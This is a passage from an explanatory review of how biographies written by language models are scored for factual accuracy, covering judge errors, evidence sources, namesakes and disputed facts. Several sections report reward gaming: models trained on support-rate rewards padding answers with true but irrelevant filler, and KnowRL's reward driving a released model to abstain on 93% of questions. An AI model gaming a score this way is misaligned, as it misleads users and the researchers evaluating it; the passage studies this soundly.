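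The judge reached no verdict in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, software that checked its answer for consistency rejected its verdict. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence saying that the holiday honors those contributions, and the judge correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, the software replaced it with "not enough information". Anyone reading only that final label would have blamed the evidence source for the judge's error.

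Most of these claims were not biographical, and 34 is a small number. Finding the evidence is also a serious problem. When Pavlíček and colleagues had the same system search the full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

Two judges can also give very different results for the same claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports an audit of Reddit Answers, a service that answers questions from Reddit posts. Two automatic judges checked 2,000 of its claims against the posts. A checking model called MiniCheck marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and a general language model marked 11.0%. Both marked the same 8.7%. Both rates were highest in answers about finance, so the comparison between subjects depended less on the choice of judge than the rates did.

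In biography tests, the judge can be wrong more often when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. In the human audit by Amatya and colleagues described earlier, the judge was right in 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for all the biography claims of the unmodified model, its support rate would rise from 35.1% to about 57% (0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35). This is a rough estimate, because the audit sampled equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, mixed biographies with other answers, and gives these rates only for claims on which its two human reviewers agreed. Still, the judge's errors could plausibly make the reported rate much lower than the true one.

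### Five methods on one test

The judge and the evidence source matter most when the differences between models are small. The study by Amatya and colleagues shows this with five published methods for making models more accurate. The developers of each had reported gains, but they had used different models, questions, judges and scores, so nobody could tell which method was best. The methods work as follows:

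- **FLAME** ranks a model's own answers by support rate and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.
- **FactAlign** labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad and trains on both kinds of label.
- **KnowRL** rewards a model with +2 for a correct answer to a short question, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.
- **FactGRPO** rewards long answers for having a high support rate, with a small bonus for relevance.
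- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds that estimate to the prompt, and rewards the model for answering or abstaining accordingly.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each result in its original setting, but none fully replicated. With FLAME, the support rate on biographies was higher than published (54.2% against 47.9%), but a judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of a conventionally trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%.

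The released KnowRL model improved its score on short questions from 2.0% to 5.7%, slightly more than its developers had reported. However, the score excludes questions on which the model abstains. The released model abstained on 93% of 500 questions, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. KnowRL's reward can encourage abstaining. If a model has probability p of being right, attempting an answer gives an average reward of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, while abstaining always gives 1, so abstaining gives the higher average reward whenever p is below 2/3. Training doesn't always produce this behavior, and in one run with the published settings the model almost never abstained.

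They then applied all five methods to the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each version answered 495 biography prompts and 253 general requests for factual information, and a single judge checked every claim against up to ten web search results. The table shows the share of claims that those results supported, before and after a filter that gives no credit for irrelevant claims.

| Version of the model | Claims per biography | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | General prompts | General prompts, filtered |
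|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

None of the four methods that still produced long answers had a significantly higher support rate than the original model. KnowRL's was significantly lower on biographies. FAITH's lead on biographies comes from answers that average three words, because its training examples were short answers to quiz questions. Its low score on general prompts is also misleading, because many of its answers contain no claims and the scoring counts these as zero. Without them, its support rate there would be 78.1% instead of 10.1%.

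FactGRPO had the only other significant gain. Its combined score for support and recall on biographies was 1.7 points higher than the original model's after relevance filtering. The gain was similar without the filter, but not significant. The filtered gain also stopped being significant when Amatya and colleagues changed the target number of claims used to calculate recall.

These results don't prove that the methods are useless. Amatya and colleagues trained each version only once, adjusted a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model, and gave FactGRPO only about a tenth of its original training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FactGRPO, reports that it raised the same model's support rate on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1%, also with web search results as evidence. Full training might bring back some of that gain.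 The comparison does show that choices about scoring changed the results more than any of the methods did.

### Wikipedia or the web

The evidence source made the largest difference. Amatya and colleagues had the same judge recheck the same biography claims, this time against passages from each person's Wikipedia article. The original model's support rate fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the other versions with long answers also lost about twenty percentage points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and very few others.

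Changing the source also changed the ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the original model against web results but above it against Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A researcher who used only one of these sources could have concluded that FactGRPO works or that it doesn't, depending on the source. Rankings had looked much more stable when Lage and Ostermann changed the judge, but their models ranged from very weak to strong. Here the versions with long answers mostly scored within a few points of one another, so a change of source could easily reorder them.

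By a rough calculation from these averages, the web supported about 30% of the claims that Wikipedia didn't. That is three times the rate Min and colleagues found in their check of 30 claims, and just above the upper end of their confidence interval. The two results may be compatible, because Min and colleagues looked only at obscure people, about whom ChatGPT probably invented more, and their annotators could consult all of English Wikipedia. The judge in the later study saw only short passages from one article and may have missed support elsewhere on the page. Two people reviewed a sample of its Wikipedia verdicts and, where they agreed with each other, confirmed 76% of the acceptances and 78% of the rejections. The judge's errors therefore explain some of the apparent gap between Wikipedia and the web.

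### True claims that don't answer the question

A claim can also be true and supported but useless to the reader. Chen and colleagues saw this in early experiments when they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The answer identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that the model had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Its support rate was high, although it contained almost no information about Wildes.

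Amatya and colleagues call such claims filler. They found it in about two fifths of the biographies from each version of the model that wrote long answers. One version had no information about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, so it explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. The judge also accepted repetition. It twice counted the statement that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, because the second copy had "an" in place of "a".

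For the versions with long answers, giving no credit for irrelevant claims lowered the support rate by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general prompts. These drops are probably too large, because the relevance judge was often wrong when it removed a claim. Where two human reviewers agreed with each other, the judge was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

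Filler is a bigger problem when the score is also the goal of training. FactGRPO's reward, in the version that Amatya and colleagues used, is

reward = S / (1 + T) + 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model

where T is the number of claims and S the number of supported ones. Suppose a model knows little about a person and writes eight claims, three of them supported. It gets 3/9, or 0.33, plus 0.1 if the judge prefers its answer. If it adds twenty true statements about the person's profession, the first part rises to 23/29, or 0.79. Even if the padding costs it the judge's approval, the model comes out far ahead. The answer about garden designers got 0.93 for support and nothing for relevance.

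That answer came from a training run that had left out the relevance bonus by mistake. Amatya and colleagues repeated the run with the bonus and found that the reward still rose with the amount of filler. However, this shows only that the model had an incentive to add filler. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest rate among the versions with long answers, so its short training evidently hadn't made filler more common.

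Chen and colleagues have better evidence that models learn to exploit the score. They trained the same small model with different rewards and tested each version on six sets of prompts, including biographies. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's. The last column gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

| What the reward included | Support rate against web results | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
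|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support rate | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support rate and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support rate and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the highest support rate and the most supported claims gave the answers that GPT-4o judged worst. Chen and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with general statements that were correct but irrelevant. Adding relevance to the reward lowered the support rate by a few points and reversed the decline in quality. The study had no human reviewers, so both the scores and the preferences come from automatic judges.

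Publishing the number of supported claims beside the support rate exposes models that say too little, but it doesn't expose filler, which raises both figures. Jiang and colleagues propose weighting each claim by how much it adds to facts that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". The weight is −log P(claim | obvious facts), so a claim that follows from the obvious facts, such as "Joe Biden is a human", gets a weight near zero. A correct statement about soil types doesn't follow from those facts, so a test also has to check whether each claim is about the person, a check that Jiang and colleagues make optional.

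### A million articles from memory

Amatya and colleagues tested a small model that makes many mistakes. The same questions arise with the stronger model in Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMpedia*, which covers places, events and organizations as well as people. The encyclopedia began with one subject, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led American military research in the Second World War. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote an article about him from memory, without web access, and marked the terms that deserved their own articles. The software merged duplicates, dropped terms that were too general, such as "engineer", and had the model write about the rest. It repeated this until it had 1,008,947 articles.

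Tests with fixed questions cover only what the tester thought to ask. This design avoids that weakness because the model's own associations determine the subjects. Two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, started from the same point, and only 7.3% of all the subjects in roughly the first 120,000 articles from each of the three models appeared in all three collections.

To check the results, Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of gpt-5-mini's articles at random. Wikipedia had pages on 567 of the subjects. The software found each page using only the subject's name. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, then picked out up to ten claims per article and compared them with the Wikipedia page. As reported earlier, 68.4% of the claims were supported, 1.2% were contradicted and 30.5% were unverifiable.

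They also drew separate samples by distance from Bush, measured as the number of links between his article and the subject's. The rates below cover only subjects with a Wikipedia page.

| Links from the start | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported by Wikipedia | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
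| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The share of supported claims falls by 38 points from the first row to the last, and a rise in unverifiable claims accounts for all of the drop. The contradicted share is 2% or less in every row. About 96% of the subjects were at least four links away from Bush, so the lower rows are more typical of the collection than the upper ones.

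For subjects without a Wikipedia page, Saeed and Razniewski used a list of 133 websites that they considered reliable, such as other encyclopedias, government sites and news agencies. They found usable pages for 311 of the 433 subjects. The pages supported 57.6% of the claims about these subjects, contradicted 0.6% and left 41.8% unverifiable. These rates exclude the other 122 subjects.

Saeed and Razniewski found that Wikipedia supported more claims than the web did, the reverse of what Amatya and colleagues found. On a separate set of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects, Wikipedia supported 86.0% of gpt-5-mini's claims and the selected websites supported 76.3%. The two studies probably disagree because they searched the web differently. Saeed and Razniewski excluded Wikipedia from their web search and used at most three pages per subject, while Amatya and colleagues ran a separate search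 for every claim.

One person checked 99 of the judge's Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 88% of the "supported" verdicts, 82% of the "contradicted" ones and 94% of the "unverifiable" ones. This is reassuring, but the person saw each verdict before assessing it, which tends to raise agreement. The two people in Amatya and colleagues' audit did not see the judge's labels.

### Is the unverifiable share knowledge?

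Saeed and Razniewski take an optimistic view of the 30.5%. They write that the model doesn't produce more falsehoods on remote subjects, and that "evaluation cannot reach the knowledge it does encode". On this reading, gpt-5-mini encodes a great deal of knowledge that Wikipedia leaves out.

A low contradiction rate is weak evidence that a model's biographies are accurate. If a model invents a prize for a little-known botanist, no encyclopedia will contradict it, so a model that makes up details and one that gets them right could both have contradiction rates close to 1% on obscure subjects.

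Precision is high on the claims that Wikipedia does settle, about 97% on average, but the same accuracy can't be assumed for the rest. Wikipedia tends to omit obscure details, which are also the details a model is most likely to get wrong. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's support rate was far lower for obscure people than for famous ones, and searching the web recovered few of the missing claims.

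Some of Saeed and Razniewski's results suggest that some unverifiable claims are invented. When all three models wrote about the same subjects, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of gpt-5-mini's claims and 79.1% of Llama's. Combined with the models' precision, these rates imply that roughly 10% of gpt-5-mini's claims and 17% of Llama's were unverifiable. If unverifiable claims were mostly true facts missing from Wikipedia, Llama would have to know more of those facts than gpt-5-mini, despite doing worse on the checkable claims. A simpler explanation is that Llama makes more things up, although it may also just choose different details to write about.

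An earlier trial with 500 articles supports the same conclusion. Saeed and Razniewski had gpt-5-mini list high-confidence facts about the subject before writing each article. The unverifiable share fell from 6.0% to 3.4%, and the contradicted share fell from 4.5% to 3.6%. When they let the model reason for longer, the unverifiable share rose to 7.3% and the contradicted share to 8.2%, which they blamed on speculative detail. Some of what the model adds when it is less careful seems to be wrong, and some merely impossible to check.

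Some evidence supports the optimistic reading. In a later paper presenting the LLMpedia website, Saeed and Razniewski show the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society. Wikipedia supported four of its ten claims and neither supported nor contradicted the other six, but the selected websites supported five of those six. However, this is a single article about an academic conference that is unusually well documented online. Saeed and Razniewski are also more cautious in this paper than in the first. They describe the unverifiable claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination" and accept that the evidence can't settle which. They also warn that some of the articles may describe subjects that don't exist.

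The disagreement comes down to one unknown number. If q is the share of unverifiable claims that are true, and the verdicts on the other claims are correct, then

share of true claims = 68.4% + q × 30.5%

FActScore in effect sets q to 0, which gives 68.4%. The optimistic reading puts q near 1, which gives almost 99%. The 10% from Min and colleagues' check would give about 71%, the roughly 30% from Amatya and colleagues' comparison about 78%, and the five out of six from the conference article about 94%. None of these values is a proper estimate for gpt-5-mini. The 10% and 30% come from weaker models and include claims that Wikipedia contradicts, and the five out of six comes from a page the researchers chose as a demonstration. To find q, someone would have to draw a random sample of several hundred unverifiable claims and investigate each one well beyond the original source, as Min and colleagues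 did with 30.

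## Who counts as notable, and whom the test leaves out

Most biography tests sample people with an English Wikipedia article, who are a small and unusual group. Even if a tester settled every unverifiable claim, the test would measure a model's accuracy only on the people sampled. That may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a nurse, a local councillor or a poet known mainly to readers of Tamil.

### What a Wikipedia article selects for

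Testers require a person to have a Wikipedia article mainly because they need something to check the model's answer against. But models also learn from Wikipedia, so the article was probably in the training data. A test limited to people with articles therefore largely measures how well a model recalls its training text. Someone famous among speakers of another language usually doesn't qualify without an English article.

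ChatGPT's support rate fell steeply from famous to obscure people, but even the most obscure people in that study had an article. The drop suggests that ChatGPT would do even worse on people without one. The model has less to recall about them, and the tester has less to check its claims against.

Having an article doesn't guarantee good documentation either. In *REVERSUM*, Adak, Meher and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft additions to Wikipedia biographies of middling quality, using 102 autobiographies and book-length biographies as sources. Human judges found 96% of the additions informative, so the books evidently contained much that the articles lacked.

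Some tests are narrower still. The set that Cowen-Breen and colleagues used in 2026 contains only computer scientists, so it can't be used to test whether a model describes scientists better than it describes athletes or politicians.

### The people and things users ask about

A tester can also start from what users want to know. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) extracted 7,917 names of people, places, products and other subjects from a million real chatbot conversations. They found no Wikipedia page for 52% of them. They asked 15 models for a paragraph about each subject, collected up to ten web pages on it through Google, and scored the answers against those pages with the FActScore method.

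The models consistently made more unsupported claims about subjects without a Wikipedia page. The gap persists in newer models. In Saeed and Razniewski's 2026 results, the share of gpt-5-mini's claims supported by selected websites was about 19 percentage points lower for subjects without a Wikipedia page than for those with heavily edited pages. Part of that difference probably comes from the websites' thinner coverage of subjects without a page.

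People were a hard topic for the models. For five of the 15 models, the table gives the support rate against the web pages and the share of all subjects on which the model answered.

| Model | Answered | People | Places | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.6% | 94.4% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 88.2% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.9% | 80.1% | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 67.1% | 86.0% | 85.1% |
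| Mistral 7B | 99.1% | 58.9% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

Zhao and colleagues reported separate scores for the five largest kinds of subject, and 13 of the 15 models did worst on people. The exceptions were two Claude models, which also abstained most often. They may have done well on people partly by declining to describe those they knew least about. GPT-4o scored 8 points higher than GPT-3.5 on people but only 2 points higher on places, so newer models may have narrowed the difference since 2024.

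This sample also has gaps, because Zhao and colleagues used only English messages and removed any subject for which they found no usable web page. They also removed names with more than one meaning, which excludes many people who share a name with someone else.

### When two people share a name

Chiang and Lee (2024) studied shared names in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They asked Meta's Llama 2 13B for a biography of Dick Hanley, and the model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on a swimmer called Dick Hanley, born in 1936, and an American football coach of the same name, who died in 1970. Each claim in the biography has support on one page or the other, so its support rate against Wikipedia is 100%, even though the biography as a whole matches neither man.

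This happens only if the checker may use any Wikipedia page. A checker limited to the swimmer's page would reject the date of death, but the tester would have to know in advance which Hanley the biography was supposed to be about.

To study the problem, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a name. The names have an average of 4.6 Wikipedia entries each. The prompt included five short Wikipedia passages, with titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models did not have to rely on memory.

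Chiang and Lee also proposed a different score, D-FActScore, which takes five steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. It puts claims in the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would think they were about the same person.
3. For each group, the software finds the person whose Wikipedia page supports the largest share of the claims.
4. A judge model checks every claim in the group against that person's page alone.
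5. The score is the support rate that results.

As a formula, for a biography y with claims A_y, this is

D-FActScore(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σ_i Σ I[C_i supports a], where the inner sum covers every claim a in group i

and C_i is the page matched to group i. Suppose the Hanley biography has ten claims, six with support only on the swimmer's page and four with support only on the coach's. All ten form one group, because the text reads as the story of one life. The swimmer's page fits best, so six claims count and the score falls from 100% to 60%. If the model had written that there were two men called Dick Hanley and described each in turn, the claims would form two groups and the score would stay at 100%.

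Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models. Tulu 2 is an open model built on Llama 2.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Apparent people per text | Actual people per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama almost always wrote what looked like one biography, but drew on facts about 1.7 people on average. It scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied more from the passages, but lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at telling people apart. The automatic version of D-FActScore missed many of these errors, so the gap between Llama's two scores was 9 points with automatic scoring and 16 with human annotation.

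Shared names also seem to make verdicts less certain. Chiang and Lee's two annotators agreed on 74% to 85% of the claims, depending on the model, compared with 88% to 96% in Min and colleagues' study. However, Chiang and Lee measured agreement on only ten biographies per model.

The models date from 2023, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. ChatGPT already told most namesakes apart, and current models are probably better at it. The scoring is still flawed, because a test that accepts support from any page can give full marks to a biography that merges namesakes, whichever model wrote it.

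D-FActScore can miss that a biography is about the wrong person when the right one has no Wikipedia article. If a user asks about a third Dick Hanley, whom Wikipedia doesn't cover, and the model describes the swimmer instead, the software matches the text to the swimmer's page and gives the biography 100%.

### Politicians' careers beyond Wikipedia

*PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) tests models on facts that Wikipedia leaves out. It covers 400 politicians, half of them American legislators and half cabinet members from other countries. AI agents search the web, in several languages if necessary, and compile a record, with dates, of each politician's education, party posts, jobs and relatives.

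No reference work lists these facts, so Zhu built the ground truth from what the agents found. A first batch of runs supplied the initial list. When a later run proposed a new fact, a judge model, gpt-5-mini, checked it against the web pages that the same run had saved. If the pages supported the fact, Zhu added it to the list, which he calls the consolidated ground truth. Zhu then removed everything already on Wikipedia and scored all the agents against the final list.

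An entry in the table counts as correct if its role, organization and years match the list or if the agent's own saved pages support it. Recall is the share of listed facts that the agent found. All five agents started with the person's Wikipedia article.

| Agent | Correct entries, US | Correct entries, elsewhere | Recall, US | Recall, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 91.2% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 57.7% |
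| Grok 4 Fast | 89.0% | 87.2% | 70.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.6% | 86.7% | 52.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3, larger version | 81.6% | 76.0% | 38.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3, smaller version | 81.1% | 74.8% | 38.9% | 27.6% |

The agents left out far more than they got wrong. For example, Grok submitted 33 entries on Erik Solheim, a Norwegian politician who later led the UN Environment Programme. The judge considered 32 of them fully supported, including one that only recorded "NA" for a sibling. Of the 36 facts on Solheim's list, Grok fully matched 23 and missed eight, five of which were posts he took after leaving the UN. Grok's combined score for American politicians (the harmonic mean of the two measures) fell from 0.77 to 0.50 when details such as the exact title and the start and end months also had to match.

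The Grok, Gemini Flash and Qwen models had combined scores between 0.15 and 0.25 when working from memory, and between 0.41 and 0.77 with search. Removing the Wikipedia article barely changed Grok's score, though the model needed about 15 search steps instead of 11. This is only somewhat encouraging for people without an article, because governments and newspapers document politicians much better than most people.

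The design probably makes the agents look better than they are. A fact that no agent found is missing from the list, so true recall is lower than the table shows. An agent that copies an error from a web page can also get credit for it, since the page supports the error.

The judge's instructions add to this, because they tell it to choose "likely true" from four verdicts (true, likely true, uncertain and false) when the evidence is thin or ambiguous. Zhu reports no comparison with a stricter rule, but an example shows the effect if "likely true" counts as support. Suppose the list has 30 facts, and an agent submits 20 entries, 16 of them on the list and four with thin evidence. Under a strict rule, 80% of its entries count as correct and its recall is 53% (16/30). Under the lenient rule, the four doubtful entries join the list, so 100% count as correct and recall is 59% (20/34). The recall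 of another agent that found 15 of the original facts and none of the doubtful ones drops from 50% to 44%, although its answer hasn't changed.

Zhu checked the list in two ways. Student annotators rescored the results for 40 politicians, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.87. A separate search service checked 2,243 accepted facts and identified 82 (3.7%) as false. So the lenient rule probably let in few obvious falsehoods, but facts with thin evidence are also the hardest for a search service to refute.

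The agents' instructions also encouraged some guessing. Agents had to assume that a person was alive unless they found definite information about a death, and to leave no gaps in a career, recording unemployed years as "Unemployed". An agent that couldn't find out what someone did for three years might therefore report that the person was unemployed.

Four of the five agents had lower recall on politicians outside the United States. Zhu attributes the gap to fewer English sources and the difficulty of reading foreign government records. Zhu mentions drops of up to about 40% in the combined score, but the largest drop in the published tables among agents with web access is 19%, for the smaller Qwen model. The two groups aren't entirely comparable, since one consists of American legislators and the other of foreign ministers. Zhu ran the agents in late 2025 and left out the most expensive models,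 so the best current models may well find more.

### The same people in Hindi

A model's measured accuracy can also vary with the language it writes in, even for the same people. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) took 50 people from the FActScore set and asked a small open model, Qwen3.5 4B, for a biography of each in English and in Hindi. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, split the biographies into claims and marked each one correct, incorrect or uncertain. It marked 41.3% of the English claims correct but only 27.5% of the Hindi ones, although the biographies were of similar length (an average of 12.7 and 11.7 claims). The paper doesn't name a source of evidence for the judge, so these figures are not the share of claims supported by a particular text.

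They then tried to transfer some of the model's English knowledge to Hindi. Their method compares the probability the model assigns to a sentence after the words "The following statement is factually true" with the probability it assigns after the same words ending in "false". The difference roughly measures how far the model treats the sentence as true. They trained the model to make this difference for a Hindi sentence match the one for its English translation. The share of Hindi claims judged correct rose to 32.9%, and the number of correct claims per biography rose from 3.2 to 3.6. Training the model to match both probabilities separately raised the share almost as much, to 32.4%, but the number of correct claims per biography fell to 2.7 because the biographies got shorter.

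To test the judge, two of the researchers labelled the claims in eight biographies per language, using the web.

| Language | Claims | The two people agreed | Judge agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 109 | 88.1% | 75.7% |
| German | 71 | 88.7% | 85.9% |
| Hindi | 71 | 100% | 83.1% |

Two people with web access disagreed about one English claim in eight, which is a lot for a subject researchers chose because its facts seemed settled. The annotators agreed on every Hindi claim, but they spoke neither Hindi nor German and worked from machine translations, and the errors may have been more obvious, so their agreement doesn't show that facts are clearer in Hindi. The judge's disagreements with people might explain part of the 14-point gap between English and Hindi, but they could also cancel out.

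A larger model might show a smaller gap, but Srey and colleagues used only this model for the biography test. They also chose people from English Wikipedia for both languages. A fairer test of Hindi would include people Hindi speakers ask about, some of whom may have no English article.

### Gender, nationality and occupation

Zhu's comparison by country measures accuracy directly. For gender and occupation, the closest evidence concerns how far a reader can trust a model's confidence. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, had two small models write biographies of 8,541 people named in the short answers to real Google queries or in the accompanying Wikipedia articles. They used Wikidata to sort these people into 77 overlapping groups by gender, region, whether they played professional sport, whether the film database IMDb listed them,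 and how many properties Wikidata recorded for them.

Liu and Wu tested calibration, meaning whether a confidence score matches the actual rate of correct claims. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are correct. They scored each claim by the share of repeated answers that contained it, then adjusted the scores to fit a set of biographies with known verdicts. They did this once without using the groups and once with them.

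The table shows the typical gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama 2 7B, calculated as the square root of the published error.

| People | Adjusted without groups | Adjusted with groups |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Few Wikidata properties, European or Middle Eastern | 24.1 points | 7.9 points |
| Few Wikidata properties, not professional athletes | 16.3 points | 3.6 points |
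| Few Wikidata properties, women | 15.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Few Wikidata properties, professional athletes | 5.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Women without an IMDb entry | 3.3 points | 4.4 points |

Scores that didn't account for the groups were almost perfectly calibrated overall but off by 24 points for one group. The five groups that gained most from the second adjustment were all made up of people with few Wikidata properties, and the same five gained most with the other model, Mistral 7B. Sparse documentation seems to matter more than gender, since the gap was small for women without an IMDb entry. But Liu and Wu don't give the matching figure for men with few properties, so we can't rule out a gender difference among poorly documented people from the table.

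Among people with few properties, the gap was three times as large for non-athletes as for athletes. This may be because athletes' biographies follow a predictable pattern of teams, seasons and medals.

These figures show that the models' confidence was a worse guide to accuracy for some groups, not that the models were less accurate about them. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But everyone in the test set had a Wikidata entry and was named in the short answer to a Google query or in the accompanying Wikipedia article, so even the least documented people in it were better known than most.

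## When the facts of a life are disputed

For most people with a Wikipedia article, birth dates and degrees are settled, and these are usually the facts people have in mind when they consider biographies a safe test. But some birth dates have no single correct answer, and the same is true far more often of other ordinary claims, such as a person's nationality or profession.

### Six ways a simple fact can be unsettled

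Sometimes no reliable record survives. Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues (2022), in *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD*, combined seven language editions of Wikipedia with Wikidata to cover 2.29 million people. One of them was Trailanga, an Indian holy man whose recorded dates, 1607 and 1887, would mean he lived about 280 years. Laouenan and colleagues deleted the birth date, presumably because they had nothing better to replace it with. If an encyclopedia gives 1607 without comment, a biography test that relies on it counts that date as supported and the more sensible claim that his birth date is unknown as unverifiable.

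Records can also conflict. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009, in different places, as the Australian politician Tim Fischer's first year as ambassador to the Holy See. Both years may have some basis, since governments often announce an ambassador months before the person starts work.

A change of calendar can give one event two correct dates. When George Washington was born, Britain and its colonies still used the Julian calendar and began the legal year on 25 March, so his date of birth was 11 February 1731. In the Gregorian calendar, which Britain adopted in 1752, the date is 22 February 1732. A judge model that compares the two dates without accounting for the change would mark both the day and the year as wrong.

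Some people hide or alter the facts of their own lives. Eva Perón, the Argentine first lady, was born in 1919 according to her baptismal record, but the birth certificate she used when she married Juan Perón in 1945 gave 1922. Biographers generally regard the certificate as a forgery, so in this case the parish register is better evidence than the official document. People also invent degrees, so their accounts of their education may not match university records.

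In other cases, the records are clear but the category is ambiguous. Laouenan and colleagues point out that Wikidata lists Martin Luther as a citizen of the Electorate of Saxony, a state within the Holy Roman Empire, while English Wikipedia calls him German. There was no German nation-state in Luther's lifetime. Either answer is reasonable, depending on whether nationality means the state a person lived under or the people they belonged to.

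Finally, a source may be out of date. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of Wikipedia from November 2024 in which one page still described the businessman Jonathan Browning as president and chief executive of Volkswagen Group of America, a job he had left about eleven years earlier. This problem will recur, because about half of the people in Laouenan and colleagues' database were still alive when the researchers collected the data.

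Some of these claims are contested, meaning that informed people or reliable sources disagree about them. Luther's nationality is one example, because two people with all the same information can still give different answers. But nobody who knows about the calendar change disputes Washington's birthday, and nobody thinks Browning still runs Volkswagen's American business, so a test could handle both cases with better reference data.

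### How often sources disagree about a person

Laouenan and colleagues provide the best large-scale figures. For each person, they compared the birth year that appeared most often in the seven Wikipedia editions with the one in Wikidata. They did the same for death years, and made similar comparisons for gender, citizenship and occupation.

| Item | Wikipedia and Wikidata differ | Differ by a looser standard |
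|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 2.14% | 0.23% (by ten years or more) |
| Death year | 1.64% | 0.38% (by ten years or more) |
| Gender | 0.51% | – |
| Citizenship | 9.93% | – |
| Occupation | 11.04% | 7.17% (in a different broad field) |

Birth years therefore mostly deserve their reputation as uncontested facts. The sources differ for about one person in 47, usually by only a few years, but that is still more than 40,000 people. They disagree roughly five times as often on citizenship and occupation, which are just as basic to a biography and often appear in its first sentence.

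Most of the disagreement over citizenship arises, as in Luther's case, because Wikidata tends to name the state that existed at the time, while Wikipedia more often names the modern country. Many of the differences in occupation are also small, such as when one source lists a person under politics and the other under the military.

These rates could understate real disputes. Wikidata takes much of its content from Wikipedia, so the two often agree because of copying. Using the most common year also hides any language edition that gives a different one. And because Laouenan and colleagues compared only years, they couldn't detect conflicts over the day or month, which include most of the effects of calendar changes. On the other hand, some of the mismatches must be typing or extraction errors. The 2.14% is therefore only a rough guide to how many birth years historians would dispute.

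A missing date is more common than a conflicting one. Among people with an English Wikipedia article, 8.15% had no birth date in any of the sources. A model that supplies a date for one of these people may be right, but a tester who relies on these sources can't check the date.

Laouenan and colleagues also had ten students check the finished entries for 4,999 people, with two students checking each person. The error rate was below 0.3% for the 1,000 best-known people and almost 1% for the least documented. However, the students compared the database with Wikipedia and Wikidata, so these rates mainly show that the software copied its sources correctly, not that the sources were right.

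### How Wikidata stores more than one date

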